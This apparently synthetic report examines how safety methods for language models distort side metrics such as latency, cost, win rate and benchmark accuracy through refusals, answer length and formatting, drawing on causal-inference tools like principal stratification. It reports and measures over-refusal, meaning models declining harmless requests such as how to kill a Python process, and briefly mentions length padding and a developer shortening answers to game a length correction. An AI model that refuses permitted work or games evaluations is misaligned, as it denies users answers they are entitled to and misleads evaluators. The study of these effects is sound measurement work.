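# Side Metrics That Depend on the Behavior a Safety Method Changes

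## Side metrics and the behaviors they depend on

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to a request, called a prompt. To get a model to refuse harmful requests, developers use safety methods. They can train the model further on examples of good conduct, filter its input or output, add standing instructions to every conversation (a system prompt), or alter decoding, the procedure that picks each next piece of text. A paper that proposes a safety method reports a safety result, such as the share of harmful requests that the model still answers. It also reports side metrics, which are numbers meant to show what the method worsens or preserves. Four common side metrics are latency, cost, win rate and capability score.

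All four side metrics depend on how much the model writes, how often it declines to answer and how it formats its text. Safety methods tend to change these behaviors, so a side metric can shift even if the model is no faster, better or more capable.

### What the four metrics measure

Models read and write text in tokens, pieces that average somewhat less than an English word. They produce output one token after another, so a long answer takes longer than a short one. Latency is the time between sending a request and receiving the end of the response. Roughly,

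latency = time to first token + (number of output tokens × time per output token),

where the time to first token is the delay before any output appears.

Cost is measured in either money or computation. The monetary cost is the number of input and output tokens multiplied by a provider's prices. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (DatologyAI team, 2026) approximates the computation for one response as 2*Nn* arithmetic operations, where *N* is the number of active parameters (the learned numbers that the model uses for each token) and *n* is the number of output tokens. The team estimates that halving the output length roughly halves both the bill and the response time.

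A win rate requires a judge to compare two models' answers. In AlpacaEval, described in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), the evaluated model and a fixed baseline model answer the same 805 instructions. Another language model, the LLM judge, reads both answers to each instruction and outputs the probability that the evaluated model's is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. A model compared with itself scores 50%. In simpler versions, the judge just picks a winner, and the win rate is the share of prompts the evaluated model wins.

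A capability score is a model's accuracy or pass rate on a benchmark of tasks with checkable answers, such as the school math problems in GSM8K. The model usually replies in free text, so a script has to find the final answer (answer extraction), for example by taking the number after "the answer is", and compare it with the answer key. If the script finds nothing, the result is a parse failure, and the item normally counts as wrong even if a human reader would see the right answer.

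Some benchmarks show how much format affects a score. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses IFEval, a set of about 500 prompts with instructions that a program can check, and scores it in two ways. Strict accuracy requires exact compliance, while loose accuracy allows small differences in phrasing or formatting, so any gap between the two scores on the same responses comes from those differences.

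### Refusals and over-refusals

A refusal is a response that declines the request. The model may write it, or a filter may block the request and the user sees a stock message. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) counts both cases in one refusal rate, which makes sense for side metrics because the user gets no answer either way. One decoding method in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) combines the two. Generation stops when the model emits a token that marks harmful content, and an operator can then insert a standard refusal.

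Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request. *Read the Scene, Not the Script* (Wu, Quan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "How to kill a Python process?", a routine question about stopping a computer program, which models often refuse because of the word "kill". The standard test for over-refusal is *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), which has 250 safe prompts that a well-calibrated model should answer and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. According to *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026), safety training often causes over-refusal.

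Over-refusal rates vary widely with the model and the prompts. Wu and colleagues measured rates from about 5% to 65% across twelve models on harmless questions in alarming contexts. They built those questions to provoke refusals, so the rates are a poor guide to everyday use. But over-refusal also occurs on ordinary benchmarks. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) tracks refusals on seven standard sets of mathematics, coding and knowledge questions, where models trained with Deep Alignment, a form of safety training, often refused at least 10% of the questions.

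The measured refusal rate can be wrong. Researchers commonly identify refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", using an LLM judge, or both. When the DatologyAI team searched for such phrases in answers to questions about images, the search flagged about 13,500 responses, but an LLM judge classified only about 5% of them as real refusals. Many of the others were proper answers like "there are no zebras in this image". Judges make mistakes too. In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), human annotators checked 500 responses that a judge had labelled as refusals and found a substantive answer in 27.2% of them.

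### Which way each behavior pushes

The table gives the usual direction of each effect, with everything else held equal.

| Behavior | Latency | Cost | Win rate | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answers | Up | Up | Up | Up if the added text is useful reasoning, otherwise little change |
| More refusals | Down | Down | Down | Down |
| Changed format | Little change, apart from added tokens | Little change, apart from added tokens | Up with more lists | Down if answer extraction fails |

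Refusals lower latency and cost because they are short. Wu and colleagues found that a refusal typically halves the length of a response, and that refusals by Meta's Llama models are only 5–6% of normal length. Models that write out their reasoning before answering save less, since they still generate that reasoning when they refuse. The saving also depends on when the refusal happens. A filter that blocks the prompt avoids generation entirely, whereas one that replaces the finished answer saves nothing, because the model has already generated every token, and the check itself adds time.

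Longer answers tend to raise a model's win rate. When Dubois and colleagues told the same model to be as detailed as possible instead of concise, its win rate rose from 22.9% to 64.3%. Length-controlled win rates are meant to remove this effect. The paper by Dubois and colleagues also names bullet lists as one of the superficial features that LLM judges reward. In medicine, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the winning answers in pairwise comparisons were systematically longer than the losing ones, but not correspondingly better on safety-critical quality. Refusals lower win rates, since a bare refusal of a harmless prompt will usually lose to an answer.

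Capability scores fall when a model refuses more, because a refused question earns no points. *RefusalBench* (2025), a test of when models should decline, gives a score of 0 to a wrongly refused question. A drop in refusals can also look like a gain in ability. In *SafeLawBench* (2025), a set of legal questions, accuracy rose for every model when the prompt included one worked example, and it rose most for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The paper suggests that this model may simply have refused less often, in which case its knowledge of the law need not have changed.

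The "longer answers" cell for capability is the least settled of the twelve. The DatologyAI team compared small vision-language models, which answer questions about images, and found that generic wordiness did not improve accuracy in any of eight groups of tasks. Step-by-step reasoning beat concise answers in four of the eight groups for models with 2 billion parameters, but in only one for models with 4 billion. A safety method that shortens reasoning may therefore lower a capability score, while one that only removes generic wordiness probably will not.

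### An invented latency example

Suppose a model without any safety method answers every prompt in 400 tokens. The time to first token is 0.3 s and each token takes 25 ms, so every response takes 0.3 + 400 × 0.025 = 10.3 s.

Now suppose a developer adds a safety method that increases the time per token by 10%, to 27.5 ms, and makes the model refuse 20% of the prompts in 20 tokens each. These numbers are invented, but the refusal length is realistic because the fixed refusals in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) average about 17 words.

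| | Without the method | With the method |
|---|---|---|
| Time for a real answer | 10.3 s | 11.3 s |
| Time for a refusal | – | 0.85 s |
| Share of refusals | 0% | 20% |
| Mean latency | 10.3 s | 9.2 s |

The mean with the method is 0.8 × 11.3 + 0.2 × 0.85, or about 9.2 s. The method therefore appears to make the model about 11% faster, although every user who gets a real answer waits about 10% longer. The mean shows a slowdown only when the refusal share is below a threshold of just under 10%. Above that threshold, the time saved by refusals outweighs the extra time spent on real answers.

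Cost shifts in the same way. Mean output drops from 400 tokens to 324, a saving of 19% on output tokens. The DatologyAI team has a formula that traces such a gap to its origins. Let *P* be the share of refusals, *R* the mean length of a refusal and *A* the mean length of a real answer, for a model *a* and a comparison model *b*. The difference in mean length is then

(*P*ₐ − *P*ᵦ)(*R*ᵦ − *A*ᵦ) + *P*ₐ(*R*ₐ − *R*ᵦ) + (1 − *P*ₐ)(*A*ₐ − *A*ᵦ).

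The terms stand for refusing more often, refusing more briefly and answering more briefly. In the invented example, refusals are 20 tokens long on both sides, and the whole gap comes from refusing more often: 0.2 × (20 − 400) = −76 tokens.

The team devised the formula to check whether its models had a lower mean length only because they refused more, and found that they did not. On standard benchmarks, shorter answers accounted for at least 98% of the gap in every comparison. On a smaller set of prompts, about a tenth of which the team had written to elicit refusals, shorter answers still accounted for 75% and 92% of the gap in two comparisons. A lower mean length can therefore come from shorter answers or from more refusals, and the mean alone is not enough to tell which. Finding out how large these effects are for actual defenses requires measuring latencies.

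### Two precedents

The problem arose earlier in machine translation. In *BLEU*, Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) proposed grading translations by precision, the share of a translation's words and phrases that also occur in human reference translations. Precision alone rewards very short output. In their example, the references are 16 to 18 words long and the output is just "of the", which gets perfect precision because both words, and the pair, occur in a reference. They therefore multiplied the score by a brevity penalty, which equals 1 if the output's total length *c* exceeds the reference length *r*, and e^(1 − *r*/*c*) otherwise. Output half as long as the reference keeps about 37% of its score, and "of the", if it were the whole test, would keep less than 0.1%. Overlong output needed no penalty because surplus words already lower precision.

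Refusals caused the same kind of problem in *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a benchmark of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions. It counts an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that always replied "No comment" would be perfectly truthful. *TruthfulQA* therefore scores informativeness as well. Its best result came from a prompt that included an instruction telling OpenAI's GPT-3 to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. Compared with the default prompt, this raised the share of truthful answers from 20.4% to 58.1% but lowered the share of informative answers from 97.6% to 63.3%. The share that were both truthful and informative rose only from 18.2% to 21.4%. *WebGPT* (2021), which tested a version of GPT-3 with a web browser, also reports the share of answers that are both.

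### Why the dependence stays silent

Side metrics for safety methods seldom come with a companion score of this kind. Zhang and colleagues reviewed six earlier benchmarks and four papers that introduced defenses, and found that they typically covered only some of over-refusal, task performance and inference cost. Papers that do report a side metric usually omit the mean length, refusal rate or parse-failure rate that produced it. The omission matters because quite different methods can produce the same number. In the invented example, a method would also have a latency of 9.2 s if it refused nothing and cut the time per token to 22.3 ms, or if it left the speed unchanged and shortened every answer to 356 tokens. An operator would want to know which method they were installing, but the latency column would be identical for all of them. Capability scores have the same gap. *Defenses Against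 Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* defines the loss of utility in the common way, as accuracy with the defense minus accuracy without it, so a refused question, a wrong answer and a right answer that the script could not read all count the same.

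## Theory: which effect a side metric measures

Suppose a capability score falls by ten points after safety training. The training may have damaged the model's knowledge, or the model may now decline questions that it could still answer. Statisticians have separate names for these two effects. They developed the theory mostly for medicine and the social sciences, where some patients die before anyone can measure their health and some people never reply to a letter. The theory is easier to apply to language models in one respect, because a researcher can run two versions of a model on the same prompt, while a doctor cannot give one patient both treatments.

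### Mediators and confounders

A causal diagram has an arrow from each cause to its effect. For a safety method and a side metric, the arrows are:

```
safety method  →  refusal, length, format  →  side metric
safety method  →  side metric
prompt         →  refusal, length, format
prompt         →  side metric
```

Refusal, length and format are mediators because the safety method changes them and they change the metric. The second line covers every other way the method can change the metric, such as lost knowledge or slower generation. The last two lines account for differences between prompts. An alarming topic makes a refusal more likely, a hard question makes a right answer less likely, and some questions are both alarming and hard. *Truncation by death in the sufficient-cause framework* has nearly the same diagram for a clinical trial. Treatment and age both affect survival and quality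 of life, and quality of life is undefined for patients who have died.

A confounder, unlike a mediator, influences both the metric and the choice of which version to run. In a benchmark test, researchers give the same prompts to both versions, so nothing about a prompt affects which version answers it, and length cannot be a confounder in the strict sense. Researchers use these terms loosely. Dubois and colleagues call length a confounder in some places and an "undesirable" mediator in others, but only the second term fits their benchmark.

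True confounders can appear in data from everyday use. If an operator sends long reports to an unfiltered model and short chats to a filtered one, the requested length affects both which version runs and how long the user waits. Adjusting for requested length removes this bias from the comparison, but adjusting for a mediator removes part of the safety method's own effect, which makes sense only if the researcher wants to measure the rest.

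### Total and direct effects

Let *T* be 1 with the safety method and 0 without it. For a given prompt, let *M*(*T*) be the value that the mediator takes, and let *Y*(*T*, *m*) be the metric if the mediator has the value *m*. Three effects, each an average over prompts, are then:

- **Total effect:** *Y*(1, *M*(1)) − *Y*(0, *M*(0))
- **Controlled direct effect at *m*:** *Y*(1, *m*) − *Y*(0, *m*)
- **Natural direct effect:** *Y*(1, *M*(0)) − *Y*(0, *M*(0))

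The total effect is the change through every route. The controlled direct effect is the change that remains if the mediator has the same value for all prompts, with and without the method. The natural direct effect instead fixes the mediator for each prompt at the value it would have had without the method.

The invented latency example from the previous section illustrates all three effects. Mean latency fell from 10.3 s to 9.2 s, so the total effect is −1.1 s. The controlled direct effect at 400 tokens is +1.0 s, because each token takes 2.5 ms longer. At 20 tokens it is +0.05 s, so a controlled direct effect means little unless the researcher also reports *m*. The natural direct effect is +1.0 s, because the original model always wrote 400 tokens. If its answers had varied in length, the natural direct effect would be 2.5 ms times their mean length.

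Which effect matters depends on the decision. The total effect matters to a user who gets the refusals and to an operator who pays the bill. A researcher who asks whether safety training damaged a model's knowledge needs a direct effect, with the mediator, refusal, fixed so that the model answers the question. An engineer who compares the decoding speed of two defenses needs a controlled direct effect at a fixed length. Length-controlled win rates are also of this type, since Dubois and colleagues modelled their regression on methods for estimating controlled direct effects.

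### Dropping refused prompts

Scoring only the questions that a model answered can misstate the direct effect on knowledge. In an invented example, the original model answers 100 harmless questions and gets 70 right. The safer version refuses 20 of them and gets 60 of the other 80 right, so its score rises from 70% to 75%. But the original gets 62 of those same 80 right, so the safer version does slightly worse on the questions that both answer. Its score rises because the 20 questions it refuses are harder ones, of which the original gets only 8 right.

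| Accuracy over | Original | Safer version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 prompts, with refusals counted as wrong | 70% | 60% | −10 points |
| The prompts that each version answered | 70% | 75% | +5 points |
| The 80 prompts that both versions answered | 77.5% | 75% | −2.5 points |

The drop of 10 points is the total effect. Accuracy over answered prompts rises by 5 points, even though the safer version got fewer questions right than the original, both overall and among the 80 it answered. It rises because the 20 hard questions that the safer version refused are excluded from its score but not from the original's. Excluding them from both raises the original's accuracy from 70% to 77.5%. The apparent gain therefore combines 7.5 points from an easier set of questions with a loss of 2.5 points on that set. If the refusals had fallen on easy questions, the same comparison would have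 exaggerated the loss.

This is an instance of post-treatment conditioning, which means comparing only cases selected by something the treatment changed. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, explain it with a hypothetical civics class meant to raise voter turnout. Suppose researchers assign students to the class at random, measure political interest afterwards and compare only the students with low interest. Those who stayed uninterested despite the class are mostly the ones least likely to vote anyway, often the poorest. The uninterested students in the control group include many who would have become interested if they had taken the class. The class can therefore seem to reduce turnout even if it has no effect on voting.

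In their simplest model, the comparison among selected cases gives

observed difference = *τ* + *γ* × (mean *u* of selected treated cases − mean *u* of selected untreated cases),

where *τ* is the true effect, *u* is a trait that nobody measured and *γ* is the influence of that trait on the outcome. Random assignment makes the expected difference in brackets zero for the full sample, but selection after the treatment undoes this. The bias can go in either direction and be of any size. In the 100-question example, *u* is how easy a question is, and the bias is the 7.5 points.

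An experiment by Montgomery and colleagues shows how large the distortion can get. They described a Colorado judge, Allison Eid, to about 1,200 people and told half of them that Donald Trump had named Eid as a possible Supreme Court nominee. This lowered support for keeping Eid in office by 0.21 points on a four-point scale. But the endorsement seemed to raise support by 0.26 points among participants who felt ideologically close to Eid and lower it by 0.46 among the rest. Both subgroup figures are biased, because the endorsement changed who felt close to Eid. In the group that felt close, people who had read about the endorsement were about one point more conservative on a seven-point scale than those who had not. Even specialists often condition on a post-treatment variable, as 46.7% of 75 experimental studies in three leading political science journals did from 2012 to 2014.

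Coppock (2019) discusses a case that is closer to a refusal. In an earlier study, researchers emailed election officials a question about voter identification, signed with either a Latino or a non-Latino name. Officials answered 64.8% of the emails with Latino names and 70.5% of the others. The researchers then compared how friendly the replies were, which they could do only for officials who replied. If the least friendly officials ignored Latino senders, the remaining replies would make officials seem friendlier toward Latino senders than they really were.

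*The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026), a study of how steering a language model toward a persona affects its bias, includes a similar step. Over 15 default runs, a Llama model refused 37 of 1,500 questionnaire items, or about 2.5%. The researchers treated the refusals as missing answers and excluded any run in which a personality factor had more than 2 of its 16 items missing, which removed 5 of the 15 runs. The runs with a high-trait persona contained no refusals. A comparison between the two conditions therefore uses only the default runs in which the model refused few items, and nobody knows what the excluded profiles would have looked like.

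### Prompts that both versions answer

Medical statisticians make such comparisons fair with a standard method called principal stratification, which Frangakis and Rubin introduced in 2002. It groups patients by whether they would survive with the treatment and whether they would survive without it. The treatment a patient actually receives cannot change which group they belong to, so these groups can be used for comparison in the same way as age or sex.

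*Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification* (Rubin, 2006) uses an artificial example of a drug for a deadly disease. The outcome is a quality-of-life score after two years, and patients fall into four groups. The last column adds the matching group of prompts.

| Patients | Share | Score with drug | Score without drug | Matching prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survive either way | 20% | 900 | 700 | Both versions answer |
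| Survive only with the drug | 40% | 600 | – | Only the safer version answers |
| Survive only without the drug | 20% | – | 800 | Only the original answers |
| Die either way | 20% | – | – | Neither answers |

The drug raises the score by 200 points among patients who would survive with or without it, the only group with a score in both conditions. It also raises overall survival from 40% to 60%. Yet the drug looks harmful when all survivors are compared, because treated survivors average 700 and untreated survivors average 750. The treated average is lower because two thirds of treated survivors are frail patients whom the drug kept alive.

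Rubin argues against filling in quality-of-life scores for patients who died, because those scores are undefined rather than missing. He also objects to scoring death as zero, because this mixes facts with value judgments. If the four groups were equal in size, scoring death as zero would make the average effect (200 + 600 − 800 + 0)/4 = 0. The drug would look useless, even though it would leave overall survival unchanged and help everyone who would survive with or without it.

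Scoring a refused question as zero is easier to defend, since the user did not get the right answer, but it still treats a refusal as exactly as bad as a wrong answer, which is a value judgment. In the 100-question example, the original gives 30 wrong answers and the safer version gives 20. If a right answer earns one point, a refusal earns nothing and a wrong answer loses *w* points, the original scores 70 − 30*w* and the safer version 60 − 20*w*, so the safer version scores higher when *w* is greater than 1. A user may well prefer a refusal to a confident error on a medical question, but probably not on a trivia quiz.

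The main weakness of principal stratification in medicine is that nobody can tell which patients belong to which group. In a panel discussion published as *University of Pennsylvania 11th annual conference on statistical issues in clinical trials*, Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen considered a vaccine's effect on viral load among people who would catch HIV with or without it, and objected, "You have no idea who those individuals are." Devan Mehrotra, who had used the approach for the primary analysis of a landmark trial, defended it. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* adds that the estimates depend on assumptions that no real experiment could disprove.

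This weakness largely disappears for language models, because a researcher can run both versions on every prompt and group the prompts by which versions refuse. In the 100-question example, the commonly answered set contains 80 prompts, and only the original answers the other 20. The effect within the commonly answered set is −2.5 points. Measuring it requires a reliable way to detect refusals but no assumption about hidden traits.

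The commonly answered set excludes the prompts on which the safety method changed the model's behavior most. If a method refused 70% of a benchmark, the set would shrink to 30% of the prompts, and a small loss on those would not make up for the refusals to users. The set also differs between safety methods, so if one method loses 1 point and another loses 2.5, the gap may only reflect the different prompts. To rank methods fairly, a researcher needs to compare them on the prompts that every version answers.

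### Bounds on the missing answers

Running both versions does not show how the safer one would have answered the 20 questions it refused. Let *k* be the number it would have got right. Had it answered them, its score would have been 60 + *k*, between 60% and 80%. The original answered everything, so with refusal as the mediator, the controlled and natural direct effects both equal *k* − 10 points. The direct effect could be anywhere from −10 to +10 points, so the results do not determine its sign. The rest of the total effect, −*k* points, comes from the refusals.

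Any single number between these limits rests on an assumption about *k*. Using the 75% accuracy over answered prompts assumes that *k* is 15, meaning that the refused questions are as easy as the answered ones. This is implausible because the original got only 8 of the refused questions right. A better guess is that the safer version would also have got 8. In that case, refusals account for 8 of the 10 lost points and worse answers for 2.

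A researcher can also narrow the range without choosing one value by assuming that the safety method taught the model nothing new. The safer version could then have correctly answered only those refused questions that the original got right. In that case, *k* is at most 8, the score is between 60% and 68%, and the direct effect is a loss of 2 to 10 points. The researcher can partly check this assumption using the 80 answered questions. If the safer version gets many of them right that the original got wrong, the assumption is doubtful.

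Filling in the best and worst possible values for missing outcomes gives worst-case bounds. Montgomery and colleagues call these extreme value bounds and list them among the remedies for experiments that lose participants. For accuracy, the distance between the bounds equals the share of refused prompts, so the result is much less certain when a method refuses 30% of a benchmark than when it refuses 1%. The bounds don't account for sampling error, which matters in small tests, where a net difference of two right answers out of 80 could easily be chance.

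Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) faced this problem in *JudgeSense* when some LLM judges declined to give a verdict. They tested whether 25 judges return the same verdict when an instruction is reworded without changing its meaning. In one task, the judge had to pick the passage that better matched a query about COVID-19. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused about a quarter of these requests, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 5.1%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. Rewording an instruction can change whether a judge answers at all, which makes refusal an outcome of the experiment, so the paper classes removing refused items as selection on a post-treatment variable.

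Other rules for scoring refusals would have caused different problems. Counting a refusal as a disagreement would have implied that the judge gave two conflicting verdicts. Counting it as a separate verdict would have given a perfect consistency score to a judge that refused everything. Merging refusals with unreadable output would have made Sonnet's format failure rate on this task appear to be 41.7%, when it was 22.4% among the requests Sonnet attempted.

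Bellibatlu and colleagues kept the scores based on answered items but added two checks. They recomputed the agreement scores of the three Claude models on the 187 of 250 items that all three answered under both wordings. The scores moved by less than 0.01, so differences in which items each judge answered did not explain the gaps between these judges. That check excludes the refused items, for which the paper gives worst-case bounds. On a scale from 0 to 1, Sonnet's agreement score could be between 0.486 and 0.746, because 130 of its 500 pairs of verdicts were incomplete.

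If a safety method is a filter around an unchanged model, researchers can recover the missing answers by switching off the filter and reading what the model writes. They cannot do this with a model that learned to refuse in training. They could reword the prompt or write the first few words of the reply for the model, but this changes the input, and the resulting answer may be better or worse than the one the original prompt would have produced.

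### Refusals that vary from run to run

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so a model may refuse a prompt on one run and answer it on the next. This does not fit well with principal stratification, in which every unit has a fixed type. *Bayesian Causal Methods for Environmental Accountability Studies with Heterogeneous Effects*, which applies the approach to pollution rules in US counties, treats a county's stratum as an inherent characteristic. A prompt that the safer version refuses 40% of the time has no fixed type. If the original always answers it, the prompt belongs to the set that both versions answer on 60% of runs.

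Developers can reduce the randomness by setting the temperature, the parameter that controls it, to zero, but some variation often remains. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran 24 of their 25 judges at temperature zero and sent them each prompt twice. In about a third of the 98 combinations of judge and task, the two verdicts matched at least 99% of the time. In the worst combination, which used a five-point rating scale, they matched only 63% of the time. These figures concern verdicts, but a refusal that the model writes itself is also generated token by token and can vary for the same reasons.

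Repeating every prompt many times helps, provided that the researcher does not then demand an answer on every run. A prompt that the safer version refuses 10% of the time has only a 35% chance of getting ten answers in ten runs, so this rule makes the commonly answered set smaller with each repetition. It is better to weight the prompts. Let *wᵢ* be the share of runs on which the original answers prompt *i*, multiplied by the same share for the safer version. Let *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* be the accuracy of the safer version and the original on the runs that they answer. The estimate is then

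Σ *wᵢ*(*aᵢ* − *bᵢ*) / Σ *wᵢ*.

Both versions get the same weights, so neither benefits from an easier mix of prompts.

Some selection can remain even after this. A model that reasons before it replies might refuse mainly on runs where its reasoning has gone wrong. Its accuracy on the remaining runs would then overstate how accurate it would be if it always answered. Nobody can observe the answer a refusing run would have given, so the worst-case bounds apply again, but to runs instead of prompts.

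### Where direct effects stop making sense

Length is harder to handle than refusal, because a researcher cannot simply compare the prompts on which it stayed the same. Two versions of a model rarely write answers of equal length, and choosing the prompts on which they do is another post-treatment selection. The usual alternative is a regression that controls for length, but Montgomery and colleagues warn that this is also post-treatment conditioning. It gives a direct effect only under further assumptions, chiefly that no unmeasured factor influences both length and the outcome.

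That assumption can fail badly for length. Dubois and colleagues consider a developer who deliberately cuts answers short on prompts the model handles poorly. The short answers are then also the bad ones, so a naive correction attributes the bad results to length and raises the model's score. The same thing could happen without cheating if a model's answers are shorter on topics where its knowledge is limited.

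A deeper difficulty is that the hypothetical comparison may not describe anything real. Many epidemiologists hold that a causal effect must correspond to a well-defined intervention, real or imagined. *Interpretations of Studies on SARS-CoV-2 Vaccination and Post-acute COVID-19 Sequelae* applies this view to the question of whether vaccination lowers the risk of long COVID among people who get infected. It is hard to imagine an intervention that would change people's vaccination status without affecting whether they get infected, so on this view the effect is not well defined.

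A refusal "of the same length as an answer" has the same defect. Real refusals are short because there is little to say. A 400-token refusal might be a long apology, a lecture on ethics or a partial answer with warnings, and a judge would probably rate these differently. A regression still produces a number for such a refusal by assuming that extra length affects its rating as it would an answer's. It is safer to restrict the comparison to prompts that both versions answer before adjusting for length. This restriction requires less hypothetical reasoning. As *Hard, harder, hardest* points out, principal strata involve only what happens when researchers set the treatment, whereas another tradition also has them set the intermediate variable.

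Adjusting for length is questionable even among real answers, because an extra 100 tokens might be filler, a worked example or a missing step in a proof. The DatologyAI team's results for step-by-step reasoning and generic wordiness suggest that such additions have different effects. The direct effect at a given length therefore has no single value, since it depends on what the added or removed text contains.

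Adjusting for length can also hide real harm. Suppose a safety method makes a model leave out side effects when it describes a medicine, so its answers become both shorter and worse. Comparing answers at equal length may treat part of the loss in quality as an effect of length and remove it from the estimate, although a patient would be right to care about it. If the method had removed only repetition, the same adjustment would be fair.

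Experiments that change the mediator directly avoid some of this guesswork. Montgomery and colleagues consider them very difficult with human subjects, because the manipulation must alter the mediator without otherwise affecting the outcome. Length is easier to manipulate in a language model. A researcher can measure the length of the original model's answer to a prompt and then instruct the safer version to write about as much, which approximates the natural direct effect for that prompt. The instruction may also change what the model includes, so someone has to read the answers and check that only the length has changed.

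## Controlled experiments: what length and format do to a verdict

Researchers first had to separate length from quality when they began training language models on human preferences. In this training, people compare pairs of outputs, and a separate reward model learns to predict which output they prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its outputs get higher predicted scores. If people tend to prefer longer outputs, the language model learns to write more, and its ratings rise even if nothing else has improved.

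### Early checks in training from human feedback

For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts. To limit the effect of length, they kept only posts whose human-written summaries had 24 to 48 tokens. The models still learned to write longer summaries, and OpenAI's own account, *learning to summarize with human feedback*, reports that they converged to the longest length allowed. Human labelers preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter model to the human-written ones 70% of the time, or an estimated 65% at equal length. Length therefore explained about a quarter of the model's 20-point lead over an even split. It also explained about a third of the gap between this model and one of the same size that had only learned to imitate human summaries.

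*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) put the control into the labelers' instructions instead. If one summary had 100 tokens and the other 200, labelers had to imagine that the writers had been given budgets of 100 and 200 tokens, and to pick the summary that used its budget better. Length then had no significant effect on their ratings. This control requires no extra resources, but it works only if labelers can ignore the extra information in the longer text.

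In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues found that length could account for nearly all of the improvement. They trained models on three sets of preference data and compared the outputs before and after reinforcement learning. To separate out the effect of length, they sorted the outputs by length into bins 20 tokens wide, measured how much the reward rose within each bin, and averaged these gains, giving more weight to bins with more outputs. This estimates how much the reward would have risen if the lengths had stayed the same.

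| Data | Mean length before and after (tokens) | Total reward gain | Gain within bins | Share not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (general questions) | 100 → 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2.0% |
| Stack Exchange (technical questions) | 203 → 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53.4% |
| RLCD (conversations) | 59 → 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27.2% |

The share is highest for Stack Exchange, probably because those outputs were already close to the length limit, so the model could not gain much by writing more.

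The 2.0% for WebGPT is less reliable than the other figures because output lengths before and after training barely overlapped, so few bins contained enough outputs from both. Singhal and colleagues repeated the analysis with a stronger penalty for straying from the original model, which kept the mean length at 120 tokens. The share not due to length rose to 15.1%, which is still small. Sorting by length also conditions on a post-treatment variable, because training changed the lengths.

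A second experiment avoids both problems. Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores content:

reward = 1 − |length/*L* − 1|,

where *L* is a target length between 120 and 250 tokens, depending on the data. The reward is highest when the output has exactly *L* tokens. LLM judges then compared the resulting models with the models before reinforcement learning. The length-trained models won 56%, 59% and 64% of comparisons on the three datasets, while models trained with a real reward model won 58%, 58% and 63%. A reward that knew nothing about quality was about as good as one learned from preferences.

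Length alone does not explain the judges' preferences. The researchers also took eight answers per prompt from the original WebGPT model and kept the longest. These averaged 141 tokens but won only 48% of comparisons. The length-trained model's answers won 56% with an average of 118 tokens, so training for length must have changed something else too. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for straying from the original model ruled out repetitive padding, so the model had to become more descriptive to reach its target.

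### Length or information

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to identify what judges reward in longer answers. They split the quality that a judge perceives into two parts:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass.

Desirability is the probability that the judge accepts an answer, given features such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity. It does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, measured by conditional entropy, which is higher when the text is harder to predict from the instruction. Longer answers usually have more information mass.

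They tested each part by giving GPT-4 different instructions and having GPT-4 compare the results with its ordinary answers, so that an unchanged answer would win 50% of the time. In one set of tests, they varied desirability while keeping information mass roughly constant. Biased, illogical, inconsistent and toxic answers all won far less than 50%, while answers written to be logical or relevant won more. The most informative condition was an answer pasted three times, which tripled its length without adding information. It won less than half of its comparisons. Long answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost heavily.

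In a second set of tests, GPT-4 wrote concise or detailed answers with no instruction about desirability. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones, matching the order of their information mass. Together with the pasted answers, this suggests that the judge's verdicts depend on the information that usually comes with length, rather than on length itself. The split between desirability and information mass is still only a model. Hu and colleagues assume that the two parts add up, and entropy cannot be used to distinguish a useful detail from a surprising but irrelevant one, so they need desirability to explain why the wordy answers lost.

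The researchers used this model to write a better prompt, which asks for a "detailed" response to raise information mass and for "relevant" and "logical" content to raise desirability. With this prompt, GPT-4's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 50% to 70.16%, and the average over six sets of instructions rose to 66.48%. Three other models gained 20 to 23 points on average. The models were unchanged, so a safety method that added a similar line to the system prompt could appear to improve a model by 20 points.

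### Comparing answers of similar length

Hu and colleagues correct for length by changing the reference answer. AlpacaEval has one reference for every instruction, but their version, AdapAlpaca, has five, which GPT-4 wrote to fit ranges of 0–200, 200–400, 400–600, 600–800 and 800–1,000 words. The judge compares a 500-word answer, for example, with the 400–600-word reference.

People also made the same comparisons. The table gives win rates for GPT-4 under three prompts. It also includes the length-controlled win rate, estimated by regression from comparisons with the fixed reference.

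| Prompt | Judge, fixed reference | People, fixed reference | Length-controlled win rate | Judge, matched reference | People, matched reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 16.0% | 10.8% | 35.2% | 28.4% | 29.6% |
| Detailed | 65.8% | 61.6% | 54.1% | 55.4% | 56.0% |
| Quality prompt | 70.2% | 66.7% | 49.4% | 57.8% | 58.9% |

With matched references, the judge's verdicts differ from people's by only about one point. The length-controlled win rate differs from people's verdicts on the fixed reference by 7 to 24 points, which Hu and colleagues take as evidence that correcting for length afterwards is unreliable.

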